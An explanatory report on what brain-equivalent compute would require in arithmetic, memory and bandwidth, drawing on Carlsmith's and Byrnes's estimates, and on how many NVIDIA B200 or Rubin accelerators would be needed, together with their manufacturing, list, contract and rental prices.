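# The hardware cost of brain-equivalent compute: accelerator prices, manufacturing costs and shortages

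## What brain-equivalent compute means and what an AI cluster is made of

Brain-equivalent compute is computer hardware whose arithmetic speed, memory and data movement match estimates of what the human brain needs. A machine that met every estimate would still need the right software to do anything a brain does, and the machine's price doesn't indicate how hard that software is to make.

Forecasters want to know what brain-equivalent hardware would cost and when someone could have it running, because the brain is the only working example of a system that can do the whole range of human mental work. If that work corresponds to some amount of computing, they can compare that amount with what money buys and roughly estimate when hardware will stop being the obstacle. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil built early forecasts this way.

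Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than thirty experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving. The foundation funds work on risks from advanced AI, and its choice of grants depends partly on when such AI might arrive. Carlsmith explains a newer use for the estimate in Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*. The hardware used to create an AI system is related to the hardware used to run it, so an estimate for the brain can help estimate when anyone could afford to create a system of that size.

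### Three meanings of "brain-equivalent"

These estimates usually measure computation in FLOPs. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on two numbers stored in a format like scientific notation. FLOP/s means FLOPs per second.

Most forecasters care about task performance. Hardware is brain-equivalent in this sense if, with suitable software, it can do the brain's tasks as well and as quickly from the same inputs, by any method. Carlsmith's examples include reading a description of a complex software problem and producing working code within an hour. The brain offers evidence of how much compute is enough, but doesn't establish the minimum. Carlsmith compares this to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge nearby is steel. One can work out how many bricks would do the job of that much steel without knowing the smallest number that would work. Carlsmith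 thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and put less than a 10% chance on more than 10²¹ FLOP/s being needed.

The compute needed to simulate the brain's neurons depends almost entirely on how detailed the simulation is. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that a coarse model of neuron populations would take 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and a model of individual molecules 10⁴³. Attendees at a workshop on brain emulation leaned towards 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵, though they were not a random sample. Much of the detail may not affect what the brain can do, so a simulation can take far more compute than matching the brain's performance on tasks. A simulation can also fail because researchers don't know enough about the nervous system they are simulating. Biologists have had a wiring map of the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built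 a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations.

Some estimates match the brain on only one raw quantity. AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* (2015) priced three such quantities separately. It estimated that, at 2015 prices, enough arithmetic would cost $100,000 to $30 quadrillion, enough communication capacity $200 million to $7 billion, and enough disk-type storage $300 to $3,000. Adding these figures would count some hardware twice, because a machine bought for its communication capacity also provides arithmetic. The lowest figure can't be used as the total either, because it covers only disks, which store data but don't compute.

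Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ also covers only arithmetic. The estimate is explicitly idealised, with as much memory and data movement available as the arithmetic requires. Anyone pricing a real machine has to account for the limits on both.

### One number's trip through an accelerator

An accelerator is a chip built for AI arithmetic, together with its attached memory. NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known kind, and Google makes its own, the tensor processing unit (TPU). A trained AI model is a very long list of numbers called parameters. The easiest way to understand an accelerator is to follow one parameter through it.

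The parameter is stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips mounted right beside the processor. In a common 16-bit format it takes up two bytes. It moves from HBM to a small, very fast memory on the processor, and then to an arithmetic unit, which multiplies it by an input and adds the product to a running total. The multiplication and the addition count as two FLOP. The finished total then goes back to HBM. *How to Think About TPUs*, part of the online textbook How To Scale Your Model by Jacob Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes this process for Google's chips.

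An accelerator's performance has three separate limits: memory capacity, memory bandwidth and arithmetic speed. NVIDIA's B200, a Blackwell-generation accelerator, has 180 gigabytes (GB) of high-bandwidth memory, enough for 90 billion two-byte parameters. Its memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between that memory and the processor, is 8 terabytes (TB) per second, so reading the full memory once takes about 22 milliseconds. Its peak arithmetic speed in the 16-bit format is 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, more than twice Carlsmith's best guess for the whole brain.

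That last comparison is too favorable to the chip. A chip can fetch data and calculate at the same time, so its speed is limited by whichever takes longer. Dividing this chip's arithmetic speed by its bandwidth shows that it can perform about 280 FLOP in the time it takes to fetch one byte. A two-byte parameter applied to only one input requires just two FLOP, or one per byte, which leaves the arithmetic units idle more than 99% of the time. Processing about 280 inputs together keeps them busy, because each parameter is then used about 280 times per fetch. *All About Rooflines*, part of Austin and colleagues' How To Scale Your Model, gives similar thresholds for other chips: about 240 inputs for one of Google's TPUs and about 300 for the H100, from NVIDIA's generation before Blackwell.

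The table compares the B200 with Rubin, NVIDIA's newest accelerator. The B200 figures come from SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*, and the Rubin figures come from NVIDIA. The last row shows the result of the division just described.

| Per accelerator | B200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit arithmetic | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
| Memory capacity | 180 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
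| FLOP per byte needed to keep busy | about 280 | about 210 |

Any FLOP/s figure depends on the number format. The B200 is four times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, but the results are less precise. The figure is also a peak, and Austin and colleagues report that H100s and B200s usually reach only 80–85% of it. The share of peak that a real workload achieves is called its utilisation, which will be well below that range if the chips keep waiting for data.

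### Servers, racks and clusters

One accelerator is rarely enough, so manufacturers put several in a server. NVIDIA's DGX B200 holds eight B200s and two ordinary processors, has 1,440 GB of HBM in total, and draws up to about 14.3 kilowatts.

Each B200 can send data to the others in its server at 900 GB per second, but to those in other servers at only 50 GB per second. *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, describes this eighteenfold drop. The chip's own memory is about nine times faster than the links inside the server and 160 times faster than the links between servers. Eighty accelerators have ten times the arithmetic capacity and memory of eight, but they are not simply ten times as useful, because a job that constantly passes numbers between servers will spend much of its time waiting for the network.

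NVIDIA responded by extending the fast links to a whole rack. Its GB200 NVL72 rack has 18 trays of four GPUs each, with nine trays of switches between them, so that all 72 GPUs communicate at the higher speed. The current version, the Vera Rubin NVL72, combines 72 Rubin GPUs with 36 ordinary processors and has 20.7 TB of HBM. The Vera Rubin line brought in $20 billion in its first quarter on sale, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, November 2026).

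A cluster is a set of servers or racks joined by a network so they can work on one job. Clusters can be very large. NVIDIA's reference design for a 100-megawatt site has 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, including the power used by the rest of the site.

### Training a model and running it

Austin and colleagues give an example of how memory capacity and bandwidth affect inference, which means running a finished model. A model with 200 billion parameters, at two bytes each, fills 400 GB. Split across 32 of Google's older TPU v4 chips, it takes up 12.5 GB per chip, and each chip needs about 10 milliseconds to read its portion. The chips have to read all the parameters for every step of text they generate, so each step takes at least about 10 milliseconds, however fast the arithmetic is.

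Training sets a model's parameters by repeatedly running the model on examples and adjusting it. This takes far more computing than using it once. Carlsmith cites an image-recognition network that used about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture and about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many.

Inference and training also require different kinds of estimate. Inference requires a rate, because a system must perform a certain number of FLOP every second to keep up with a human brain. For training, the estimate is a total number of FLOP, which a buyer can reach with many accelerators in a month or fewer in a year. A cluster that can run a brain-sized system might therefore be far too small to train one in a reasonable time.

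### Four prices for one chip

A dollar figure for "a B200" can refer to four different things, and the gaps between them are wide.

Manufacturing cost is what the chip's designer pays for the parts and assembly of one accelerator module. The figure in *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, excludes research, software, networking, the data centre and NVIDIA's profit.

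The list price is the published or quoted figure. NVIDIA does not publish list prices, according to Thunder Compute, a company that rents out accelerators. The closest substitute is a remark by NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a Blackwell GPU would cost $30,000 to $40,000. 3DTested reported that Huang later said the price would vary because NVIDIA would not be selling just the chip. Thunder Compute puts 2026 quotes for a single B200 at $45,000 to $55,000, with supply tight. That range may be too high, since Thunder Compute benefits when buying looks expensive.

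The contract price is what a particular buyer negotiates. This is the price that matters for the largest customers, who order thousands of racks, but it is usually private. Rental contract prices are easier to find. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of one-year contracts for the older H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

The rental price is what a cloud provider charges for one accelerator for one hour. It varies widely, even for identical hardware. Spheron's *NVIDIA B200 Price 2026* (2026) lists the B200 at $10.17 an hour from Spheron itself on 16 November 2026 and at about $14.24 from Amazon's cloud service in June. Beam's *NVIDIA B200 Pricing*, an undated comparison, gives a median of $6.70 across twenty providers. All of these are on-demand rates, which require no commitment. Owning the hardware at scale costs much less. SemiAnalysis'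 *NVIDIA · Blackwell* puts the cost at $1.86 per chip-hour for the largest cloud companies' GB200s, against a retail rate of $4.00.

### From a requirement to a date

Estimating the cost of brain-equivalent compute takes four steps. The first is to estimate how many FLOP/s the brain's work corresponds to, how many bytes the machine must hold, and how many bytes per second it must move.

The next step turns the requirement into a number of accelerators. Each of the three needs gives its own answer, and the largest one wins:

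N = max( F ÷ (u × f), M ÷ m, B ÷ b )

Here F, M and B are the required FLOP/s, memory capacity and memory bandwidth, f, m and b are what one accelerator supplies, and u is utilisation. Suppose the 200-billion-parameter model must generate 100 steps of text a second for a single user on B200s. This requires 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, about 2% of what one chip supplies at 80% utilisation. Holding the model's 400 GB takes 2.2 chips, and reading it 100 times a second takes 40 TB/s, the bandwidth of five chips. The model therefore needs five chips, whereas an estimate based only on FLOP/s would give one. The formula leaves out the links between chips, which can raise the number further.

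A buyer multiplies the number of accelerators by the selling price, then adds the cost of the servers and network around them, which is significant. Thunder Compute estimates that a complete server with eight B200s costs $450,000 to $550,000, or roughly $56,000 to $69,000 per accelerator. A renter instead multiplies the number of accelerators by an hourly rate and the number of hours.

The last step is to find the date. If a buyer can already afford the hardware, the date is today plus the lead time, which is the wait between ordering the hardware and having it run. If not, the forecaster has to project how fast price-performance (the computing bought per dollar) will improve, and find the year when the cost falls within the budget.

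## Estimating what the brain needs: operations, memory and bandwidth

Nobody has measured how much arithmetic, memory capacity or memory bandwidth a computer would need to do the brain's work. Researchers estimate all three from the same few counts, especially the number of synapses and how often signals reach them, and disagree mostly about what to multiply those counts by. The figures here are for one system running at the speed of one brain.

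The human brain has roughly 100 billion neurons. When a neuron fires, it sends an electrical impulse, or spike, down a fibre that branches and ends at synapses, its junctions with other neurons. The arrival of one spike at one synapse is called a synaptic event. It pushes the receiving neuron's voltage up or down by an amount called the synapse's weight, and if the voltage crosses a threshold, that neuron fires too. Much of learning consists of changes in the weights.

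### Counting operations synapse by synapse

Carlsmith tried four methods of estimating the brain's operations and relied most on the "mechanistic" one. It rests on a simplification. What goes on inside a cell matters to the brain's performance only if it changes the signals that the cell sends to others, so a model that gets the signals right can leave out the rest. The core of the estimate is one multiplication:

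FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per synapse per second × FLOP per synaptic event

Low end: 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s

High end: 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

The synapse count comes from multiplying 100 billion neurons by an average of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each.

Carlsmith assumes that neurons fire an average of 0.1 to 1 times a second, mainly because the brain has limited energy for spikes. Older estimates of the brain's computing power often used averages of 10 or 100, and some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the cortex has enough energy for an average of about 0.16 spikes per neuron per second, and that 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Electrode recordings often give higher rates, but they may over-represent active cells. By one estimate, more than 90% of neurons in part of the cat's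 visual cortex fire so rarely that recordings could miss them. However, experts whom Carlsmith consulted tended to use 1 to 10 spikes a second, and an average of 10 would raise the top of the range tenfold.

The lowest budget for a synaptic event is a single addition, which adds the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. No multiplication is needed because a spike either arrives or doesn't. The budget of 100 FLOP also covers how a spike's effect builds and fades over several milliseconds, for which the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP. It leaves a margin for whatever else the simple model misses.

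A model also has to work out when each neuron fires. Although there are a thousand to ten thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, this still takes substantial compute if the model has to update every neuron at every time step, including the many steps in which hardly any spikes arrive. Applying a very simple threshold rule to 100 billion neurons every 10 milliseconds takes about 10¹³ FLOP/s. For the same number of neurons, a model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, which reproduces many known firing patterns, takes about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents through a neuron's membrane, takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but Carlsmith thinks the brain's tasks probably don't require that much detail.

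The compute needed for learning is harder to estimate, because neuroscientists don't agree on how the brain learns. The algorithm that trains most artificial networks takes about as much additional compute as running the network. Several experts were comfortable with 1 to 100 FLOP per synaptic event for learning, the same range as for the event itself. The brain also has slower signals, such as chemicals that drift through the space between cells, and about as many non-neuronal cells as neurons. Carlsmith adds nothing for either, since the chemical signals are mostly slow and imprecise and one study put a non-neuronal cell's energy use at about 3% of a neuron's. Adding the estimates for events, firing and learning would triple the total, which is a small change in a range that spans a factor of 10,000.

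The best guess, about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, is in the middle of that range. One way to get this figure is to multiply 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second by 10 FLOP per event. Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy, warns that neuroscience has no consensus on the question and that the experts consulted may have leaned towards low figures.

### What could move the estimate

The result depends heavily on counting operations per synaptic event rather than per time step. A simulation that updates every synapse every millisecond makes 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second, which must then be multiplied by the FLOP per update. Nearly all of those updates are for synapses where no spike has arrived. A simulation could in principle skip them, but hardware designed for regular arithmetic often performs the multiplications by zero anyway.

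Dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its signals, may also do more computing than the simple model allows. In 2020, David Beniaguev and colleagues needed a seven-layer artificial network to predict the output of a detailed model of one cortical neuron. Carlsmith calculates that this network uses about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, which comes to 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain. When they removed the effect of one type of receptor from the neuron model, a far smaller network with a single hidden layer was enough. The result is only suggestive, because Beniaguev and colleagues themselves thought a smaller network might do the same job, and because they were predicting the timing of individual spikes, which the brain's tasks may not require. As a better test, they proposed training a real neuron on a task thought to need a large network, such as classifying handwritten digits.

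The range may also be too high. Carlsmith imagines applying the mechanistic method to a V100, an older NVIDIA accelerator, without knowing how it works. The chip has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and runs at about 10⁹ clock cycles a second. Allowing one FLOP per transistor per cycle gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, but the chip performs about 10¹⁴. The estimate is 200,000 times too high because it counts every transistor involved in a multiplication instead of counting the multiplication once. Counting synapses could overestimate the brain's compute in the same way. Recordings also suggest a lower number, because the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons can vary in only about ten independent ways. This may be because single neurons are unreliable and the brain uses many to represent one quantity. Carlsmith found the arguments for lower numbers more convincing overall, but nobody can yet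 say which groups of neurons a model could safely merge.

### Checks that don't count synapses

The "functional" method starts with something the brain does that a computer can also do, and scales up. Hans Moravec used it in his early forecasts, starting with the retina, which sends its output to the brain along about a million fibres. He assumed that each fibre reports ten detections of an edge or a movement per second, and that each detection takes 100 calculations, as in robot vision programs. That makes 10⁹ calculations per second for the retina. Scaling up by weight, volume, neurons, synapses or energy gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the brain. But the retina does more than detect edges and movement, such as anticipating where a moving object will be. Artificial networks trained to predict the spikes of real retinal cells imply 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain, although their designers weren't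 trying to find the smallest network that would work.

Carlsmith also made an estimate from the visual cortex. The image classifier EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10⁹ FLOP per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching that speed takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Assuming people are much better at unfamiliar pictures, and that matching their accuracy takes 100 times as much compute, the figure rises to 10¹² FLOP/s. If the task uses 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain's neurons, the whole brain comes to 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Other assumptions give anything from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The agreement with the mechanistic range is weaker evidence than it looks, because Carlsmith admits to making up the percentages and doubts that they have a clear meaning.

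Physics sets a rough upper limit on how much computation the brain can do. Under Landauer's principle, a computer must give off a minimum amount of heat for each bit it erases, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. An ordinary operation on 8-bit numbers erases at least eight bits, which would limit a computer running on the same power to about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. With the multiplier circuits used in today's chips, the limit would be nearer 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

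This "limit method" has a gap, because the brain may not work by anything like FLOPs, and a computation can in theory be very complicated while erasing few bits. Several physicists nevertheless expected the true requirement to be well below the limit, because brain tissue is far less efficient than the argument allows. A single spike in the cortex gives off at least ten billion times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. This is part of why Carlsmith thinks more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is unlikely to be necessary.

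The "communication" method compares brains and computers by traversed edges per second, or TEPS. In a TEPS test, a computer follows links, known as edges, between points in a huge network, and its score is the number of links it follows each second. Following a link takes hardly any arithmetic but requires fetching data from an unpredictable place in memory, so the score depends mostly on how well the computer moves data. For the brain, the method counts neurons as the points, synapses as the links, and each synaptic event as one traversal. AI Impacts multiplies its estimate of 180 to 320 trillion synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes a second, which gives 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS for the brain.

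The computers that AI Impacts examined managed about 1.7 billion TEPS for every 10¹² FLOP/s. If the brain had the same ratio, its TEPS score would correspond to about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. This is hard to defend as an estimate of the brain's arithmetic, because it assumes almost 600 FLOP per synaptic event, a figure that comes from how engineers designed those computers. TEPS is more useful for estimating bandwidth, which depends on the number of events.

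### Why emulating a brain takes more

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's rough 2008 estimates for brain emulation are much higher. Simulating a network of simple spiking neurons takes 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Dividing each neuron into many compartments and modelling their electrical behaviour takes 10²² FLOP/s, and modelling the cell's chemistry as well, a level they call the metabolome, takes 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Carlsmith points out that the lowest estimate doesn't fit the method behind the others, which would give 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (10¹⁵ components at 10 FLOP each, updated 1,000 times a second).

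These figures are higher than the functional estimates for two reasons. First, an emulation of this kind updates every component at every time step. A synapse that receives one spike a second is idle for 999 of every 1,000 one-millisecond steps, so updating it at every step can by itself raise the estimate by a factor of 1,000 or more. Second, an emulation keeps detail that the brain's tasks may not need. The estimates for the higher levels would be right for a brain-equivalent machine only if the brain's abilities depended on that detail.

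### An argument for 10¹⁴

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is a very conservative upper bound for a system that runs at human speed and can do original science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He assumes that engineers have understood the brain's main algorithms and spent a few years making them efficient.

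Byrnes starts from the mechanistic calculation but prefers 10¹⁴ synapses to 10¹⁵, because the higher count seems to treat all neurons like the large cells of the cortex, which have thousands of synapses each. At one FLOP per event, this gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Byrnes would reduce this by another factor of perhaps 100, because engineers who understood the algorithms could write them directly for a chip without simulating neurons. Byrnes therefore expects the requirement to be well below 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, though the post does not derive the factor of 100.

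In December 2025 Byrnes added an example from video games. The Super Nintendo console of 1990 ran at about 3 megahertz, and a programmer struggled to emulate it perfectly in real time on a 3-gigahertz PC, which is a thousand times faster. Yet in the 1990s, 25-megahertz PCs ran emulations that were good enough to play, with patches for particular games. The example makes it believable that an approximate copy of the brain's functions would need less computing than an exact simulation, but it doesn't show how much less. The programmers already knew what the console was for and could see when a game went wrong, which neuroscientists mostly can't do for a brain circuit. Byrnes worries most that researchers will miss some important principle of intelligence and compensate with much more computing.

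When Byrnes wrote, the median forecast on the site Metaculus for a human-level system five years after its first appearance was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The gap between Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ and Byrnes's 10¹⁴ is small by comparison, and it makes little difference to a buyer because a single B200 has a higher peak speed than either. Estimates of the memory needed differ much more.

### How many bytes a synapse is worth

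The simplest way to estimate memory is to assume one stored number per synapse. At one byte each, 10¹⁴ synapses require 100 TB and 10¹⁵ require 1,000 TB.

One byte is probably more than the weight itself needs. A byte can distinguish 256 levels, whereas Thomas Bartol and colleagues estimated in 2015 that a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits, or about 26 levels. Other estimates go as low as a quarter of a bit. At one bit per synapse, the brain would need 12.5 TB. AI Impacts gives a range of 10 to 100 TB.

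To use a weight, a computer must also identify the two neurons it connects. In the brain, the fibre physically links them. A computer may have to store their addresses, which take more room than the weights. John Fiala's 2007 estimate allows 48 bits to identify each synapse, 36 bits for each of the two neurons, and one byte for the synapse's state. That is 16 bytes per synapse, or 1,600 TB in total. Artificial networks avoid most of this storage by connecting their units in regular patterns, so that a weight's position in the list determines which units it connects.

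Byrnes estimates the brain's memory from how much an adult has learned, ignoring synapses. Byrnes guesses that an adult's knowledge of the sort found in a large language model, such as vocabulary, grammar and facts about insects or celebrities, would compress to 10 billion bits, about a hundredth of what such a model stores. If that knowledge takes up about a tenth of the cortex, the whole cortex would hold 100 billion bits, or 12.5 GB. As a check, permanently storing 100 bits every second for 25 years would give about 10 GB. Innate knowledge wouldn't change the total much, since the human genome holds no more than about 1 GB.

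That is a thousandth of a bit per synapse, and 8,000 times less than 100 TB. If Byrnes is right, the brain has a huge number of synapses for very little information, perhaps partly because synapses calculate as well as store. A fact used in 1,000 different calculations may need 1,000 synapses. The visual cortex is the clearest example. Each small patch handles its own part of the visual field and has to learn to detect edges on its own, whereas an artificial vision network stores one edge detector and applies it everywhere. However, the visual cortex is only 18% of the neocortex, and Byrnes has no equally neat explanation for most of the rest.

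The main reply is that an efficient circuit need not be a compressed one. The researcher Jacob Cannell, who thinks training such a system would take about 1,000 graphics cards because of memory and not arithmetic, commented on a draft that compressing the brain's knowledge would increase the computing needed to use it. A compressed file, for example, takes up little disk space, but a computer has to unpack it before using the contents, and must either find room for the unpacked version or unpack it repeatedly. Izhikevich made a similar trade in a brain simulation. He lacked the 10,000 TB needed to store the synaptic weights, so he had the computer regenerate the wiring at every time step.

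The objection doesn't apply to every saving. Storing one edge detector instead of thousands of copies saves memory and adds no arithmetic. The main open question is whether the brain's apparent waste is mostly this kind of duplication or mostly needed for fast access.

Byrnes answers with a comparison to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Running the model once and adjusting it once takes about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP. If a tenth of the cortex does similar work at 10¹³ FLOP/s, and a thought lasts 0.3 seconds, the brain uses 3 × 10¹² FLOP per thought, ten times as much. So the brain's bulky storage doesn't seem to reduce the arithmetic it has to do. The comparison is loose because it equates one pass through GPT-3 with one human thought. It also uses GPT-3 at full size, and Byrnes himself guesses that a language model stores about 100 times as much as a person's knowledge of the same kind. GPT-3's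 low compute use therefore can't show that a system squeezed into a hundredth of the space would also need little compute.

In June 2024 Byrnes raised the memory limit to about 100 GB. Kim Peek had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word, which could take 3 GB or considerably more to store. Byrnes also conceded that the original post had blurred the difference between the information a system has stored and the memory it needs to learn. A learner may have to keep track of a vast number of possibilities, nearly all of them wrong, until it has enough evidence to narrow them down to a few. That would explain why engineers often get better results by training a large model and shrinking it than by training a small one. A machine that has to keep learning as a person does may therefore need far more memory than its knowledge would fill.

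A simulation that stores just one byte for the voltage of each of 100 billion neurons needs 100 GB for the voltages alone. A memory of 100 GB or less could therefore be enough only for software that doesn't model neurons individually.

### From synaptic events to bytes per second

Bandwidth follows from the count of synaptic events. When a spike arrives at a synapse, the machine needs that synapse's weight. The weight is in memory, and there are far too many weights to keep on the processor, so the machine has to fetch it. With one byte per weight:

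10¹⁴ synaptic events per second × 1 byte = 10¹⁴ bytes per second, or 100 TB/s

A processor running a language model for many users can fetch a parameter once and apply it to all of their inputs. A processor simulating a single brain can't reuse weights this way, because spikes reach a given synapse a second or more apart on average, and in that time it has to load trillions of other weights in that weight's place. If processing each spike at a synapse takes one FLOP, the processor does one FLOP per byte fetched, while a B200 needs about 280 FLOPs per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy.

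One byte per event is a favourable assumption. Memory delivers data in blocks, so fetching single bytes from scattered places wastes most of each block. A programmer can reduce the waste by storing all of a neuron's outgoing weights together, so that one spike triggers one long read. The machine may still have to fetch the addresses of the receiving neurons along with the weights. The required bandwidth is much higher if the machine checks every synapse at fixed intervals. Fiala assumed an update every 10 milliseconds and calculated 256,000 TB/s.

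The brain avoids the problem by storing each weight where it is used. Cannell contrasts this with graphics cards from around 2022, which could do about 1,000 operations in the time they took to fetch one byte.

Byrnes doesn't think bandwidth will be an obstacle. A high-end gaming card of 2023 could read 1 TB/s, enough to go through 10 GB of knowledge 100 times a second. People also don't search everything they know whenever they have a thought. For example, someone may see nothing familiar in a painting until a friend mentions a drawing from school, and then the resemblance is obvious. If the brain had been comparing the painting with every memory, it wouldn't have needed the hint. Most of what a person knows must therefore be dormant at any moment, taking up memory but using almost no bandwidth. This argument is good for stored facts but weaker for skills like seeing and moving, which are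 in use all day. It also depends on software that can find the right memories without reading the others.

### Requirements for the later calculations

The low column follows Byrnes, with 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the revised limit of 100 GB of memory, and enough bandwidth to read a tenth of that memory 100 times a second. The middle column uses Carlsmith's best guess for arithmetic, with 10¹⁴ synapses, one byte per synapse, and one event per synapse per second. The high column uses the top of the mechanistic range, with 10¹⁵ synapses. None of the columns covers the detailed emulations, or the possibility that single neurons are as complicated as Beniaguev and colleagues' result suggests.

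| To run one brain-equivalent system in real time | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (FLOP/s) | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁷ |
| Memory capacity | 100 GB | 100 TB | 1,000 TB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1 TB/s | 100 TB/s | 1,000 TB/s |

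## Working out how many accelerators that takes

The number of accelerators is the largest of three answers, each of them a requirement divided by what one accelerator supplies and rounded up.

For the B200 and the middle requirement (10¹⁵ FLOP/s, 100 TB/s and 100 TB), the divisions are:

Arithmetic: 10¹⁵ ÷ (0.8 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵) = 0.6, so 1 accelerator

Bandwidth: 100 TB/s ÷ 8 TB/s = 12.5, so 13 accelerators

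Capacity: 100,000 GB ÷ 192 GB = 520.8, so 521 accelerators

The machine therefore needs 521 accelerators. Together they have about 1,200 times the required arithmetic at peak speed and 42 times the required bandwidth. The 0.8 in the first line is utilisation, which covers ordinary losses but not time spent waiting for memory, because the second line already counts that.

The server seller Exxact lists 192 GB of memory for the B200, and the calculations below use that figure. NVIDIA's own servers have slightly less, at 180 GB per chip. With 180 GB each, it takes 556 accelerators to reach 100 TB. Buyers have to order whole servers, so they would need 70 servers, which contain 560 accelerators.

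### Why capacity sets the number

The number of accelerators needed depends directly on the estimate for memory, though most research on the brain's computing needs is about FLOP/s. The middle estimate for arithmetic could be 900 times too low without changing that number. At one bit per synapse, the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses would fit on 66 B200s. At 16 bytes per synapse, which leaves room for the addresses of the two neurons it connects, they would take 8,334.

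Whether memory capacity or bandwidth runs out first depends on how often the software uses each weight. The size of the weights doesn't affect this, because a weight that is twice as big takes up twice as much memory and takes twice as long to fetch. A B200 can read its entire memory in 24 milliseconds, or about 42 times a second. Bandwidth runs out first if the software uses the average weight more often than that, and capacity does if it uses it less often.

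A synapse in the brain receives about one spike a second or less, far below 42. A language model that generates 100 steps of text a second uses every parameter 100 times a second, which is why the 200-billion-parameter model in the earlier example needed five chips for bandwidth but only three for capacity.

Fetching single bytes from scattered memory addresses could still reverse the order for a brain model. If each fetch read a 64-byte block, the machine would need 6,400 TB/s of memory bandwidth, which would take 800 B200s.

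### The same calculation for Rubin

NVIDIA's Rubin is the newest accelerator on sale. By 1 December 2026, NVIDIA was shipping more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month, according to *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026), an article on the Korean news site iNews24. The table applies the rule to both chips and all three sets of requirements, assuming 80% utilisation.

| Requirement and chip | Arithmetic | Bandwidth | Capacity | Accelerators needed |
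|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, B200 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Low, Rubin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Middle, B200 | 1 | 13 | 521 | 521 |
| Middle, Rubin | 1 | 6 | 348 | 348 |
| High, B200 | 56 | 125 | 5,209 | 5,209 |
| High, Rubin | 32 | 53 | 3,473 | 3,473 |

The middle requirement takes 348 Rubin accelerators, which fit in five Vera Rubin racks with room for 360. That is a third fewer accelerators than with the B200, entirely because Rubin has 288 GB of memory, and its extra speed doesn't reduce the number. Tom's Hardware reported a memory bandwidth of 22 TB/s when NVIDIA launched Rubin in January 2026, and NVIDIA now lists 19.2 TB/s, but the number of accelerators is the same with either figure.

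An accelerator can also have plenty of bandwidth but too little memory. NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPU, which is sold to work alongside Rubin, has about 80 TB/s of bandwidth but only about 500 megabytes of memory, according to Hashrate Index. Two of these chips would meet the middle requirement for bandwidth, but holding 100 TB would take about 200,000.

All these counts assume that every weight has to be in high-bandwidth memory. The ordinary processors in a Vera Rubin rack also have up to 54 TB of slower memory, so two racks can hold about 149 TB. With the high-bandwidth memory full, about 59 TB of the weights would be in the slower memory. If spikes reach those weights as often as they reach the others, the machine has to fetch 59 TB/s from the slower memory. The 72 ordinary processors in two racks could supply 86 TB/s, at the 1.2 TB/s per processor that Hashrate Index lists.

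So 144 Rubins might do the work of 348, though with little to spare. NVIDIA lists 65 TB/s per rack for the links between processors and GPUs. If that figure counts both directions, two racks can carry only 65 TB/s towards the GPUs. This arrangement would run one brain-sized model in real time, with little capacity for anything else.

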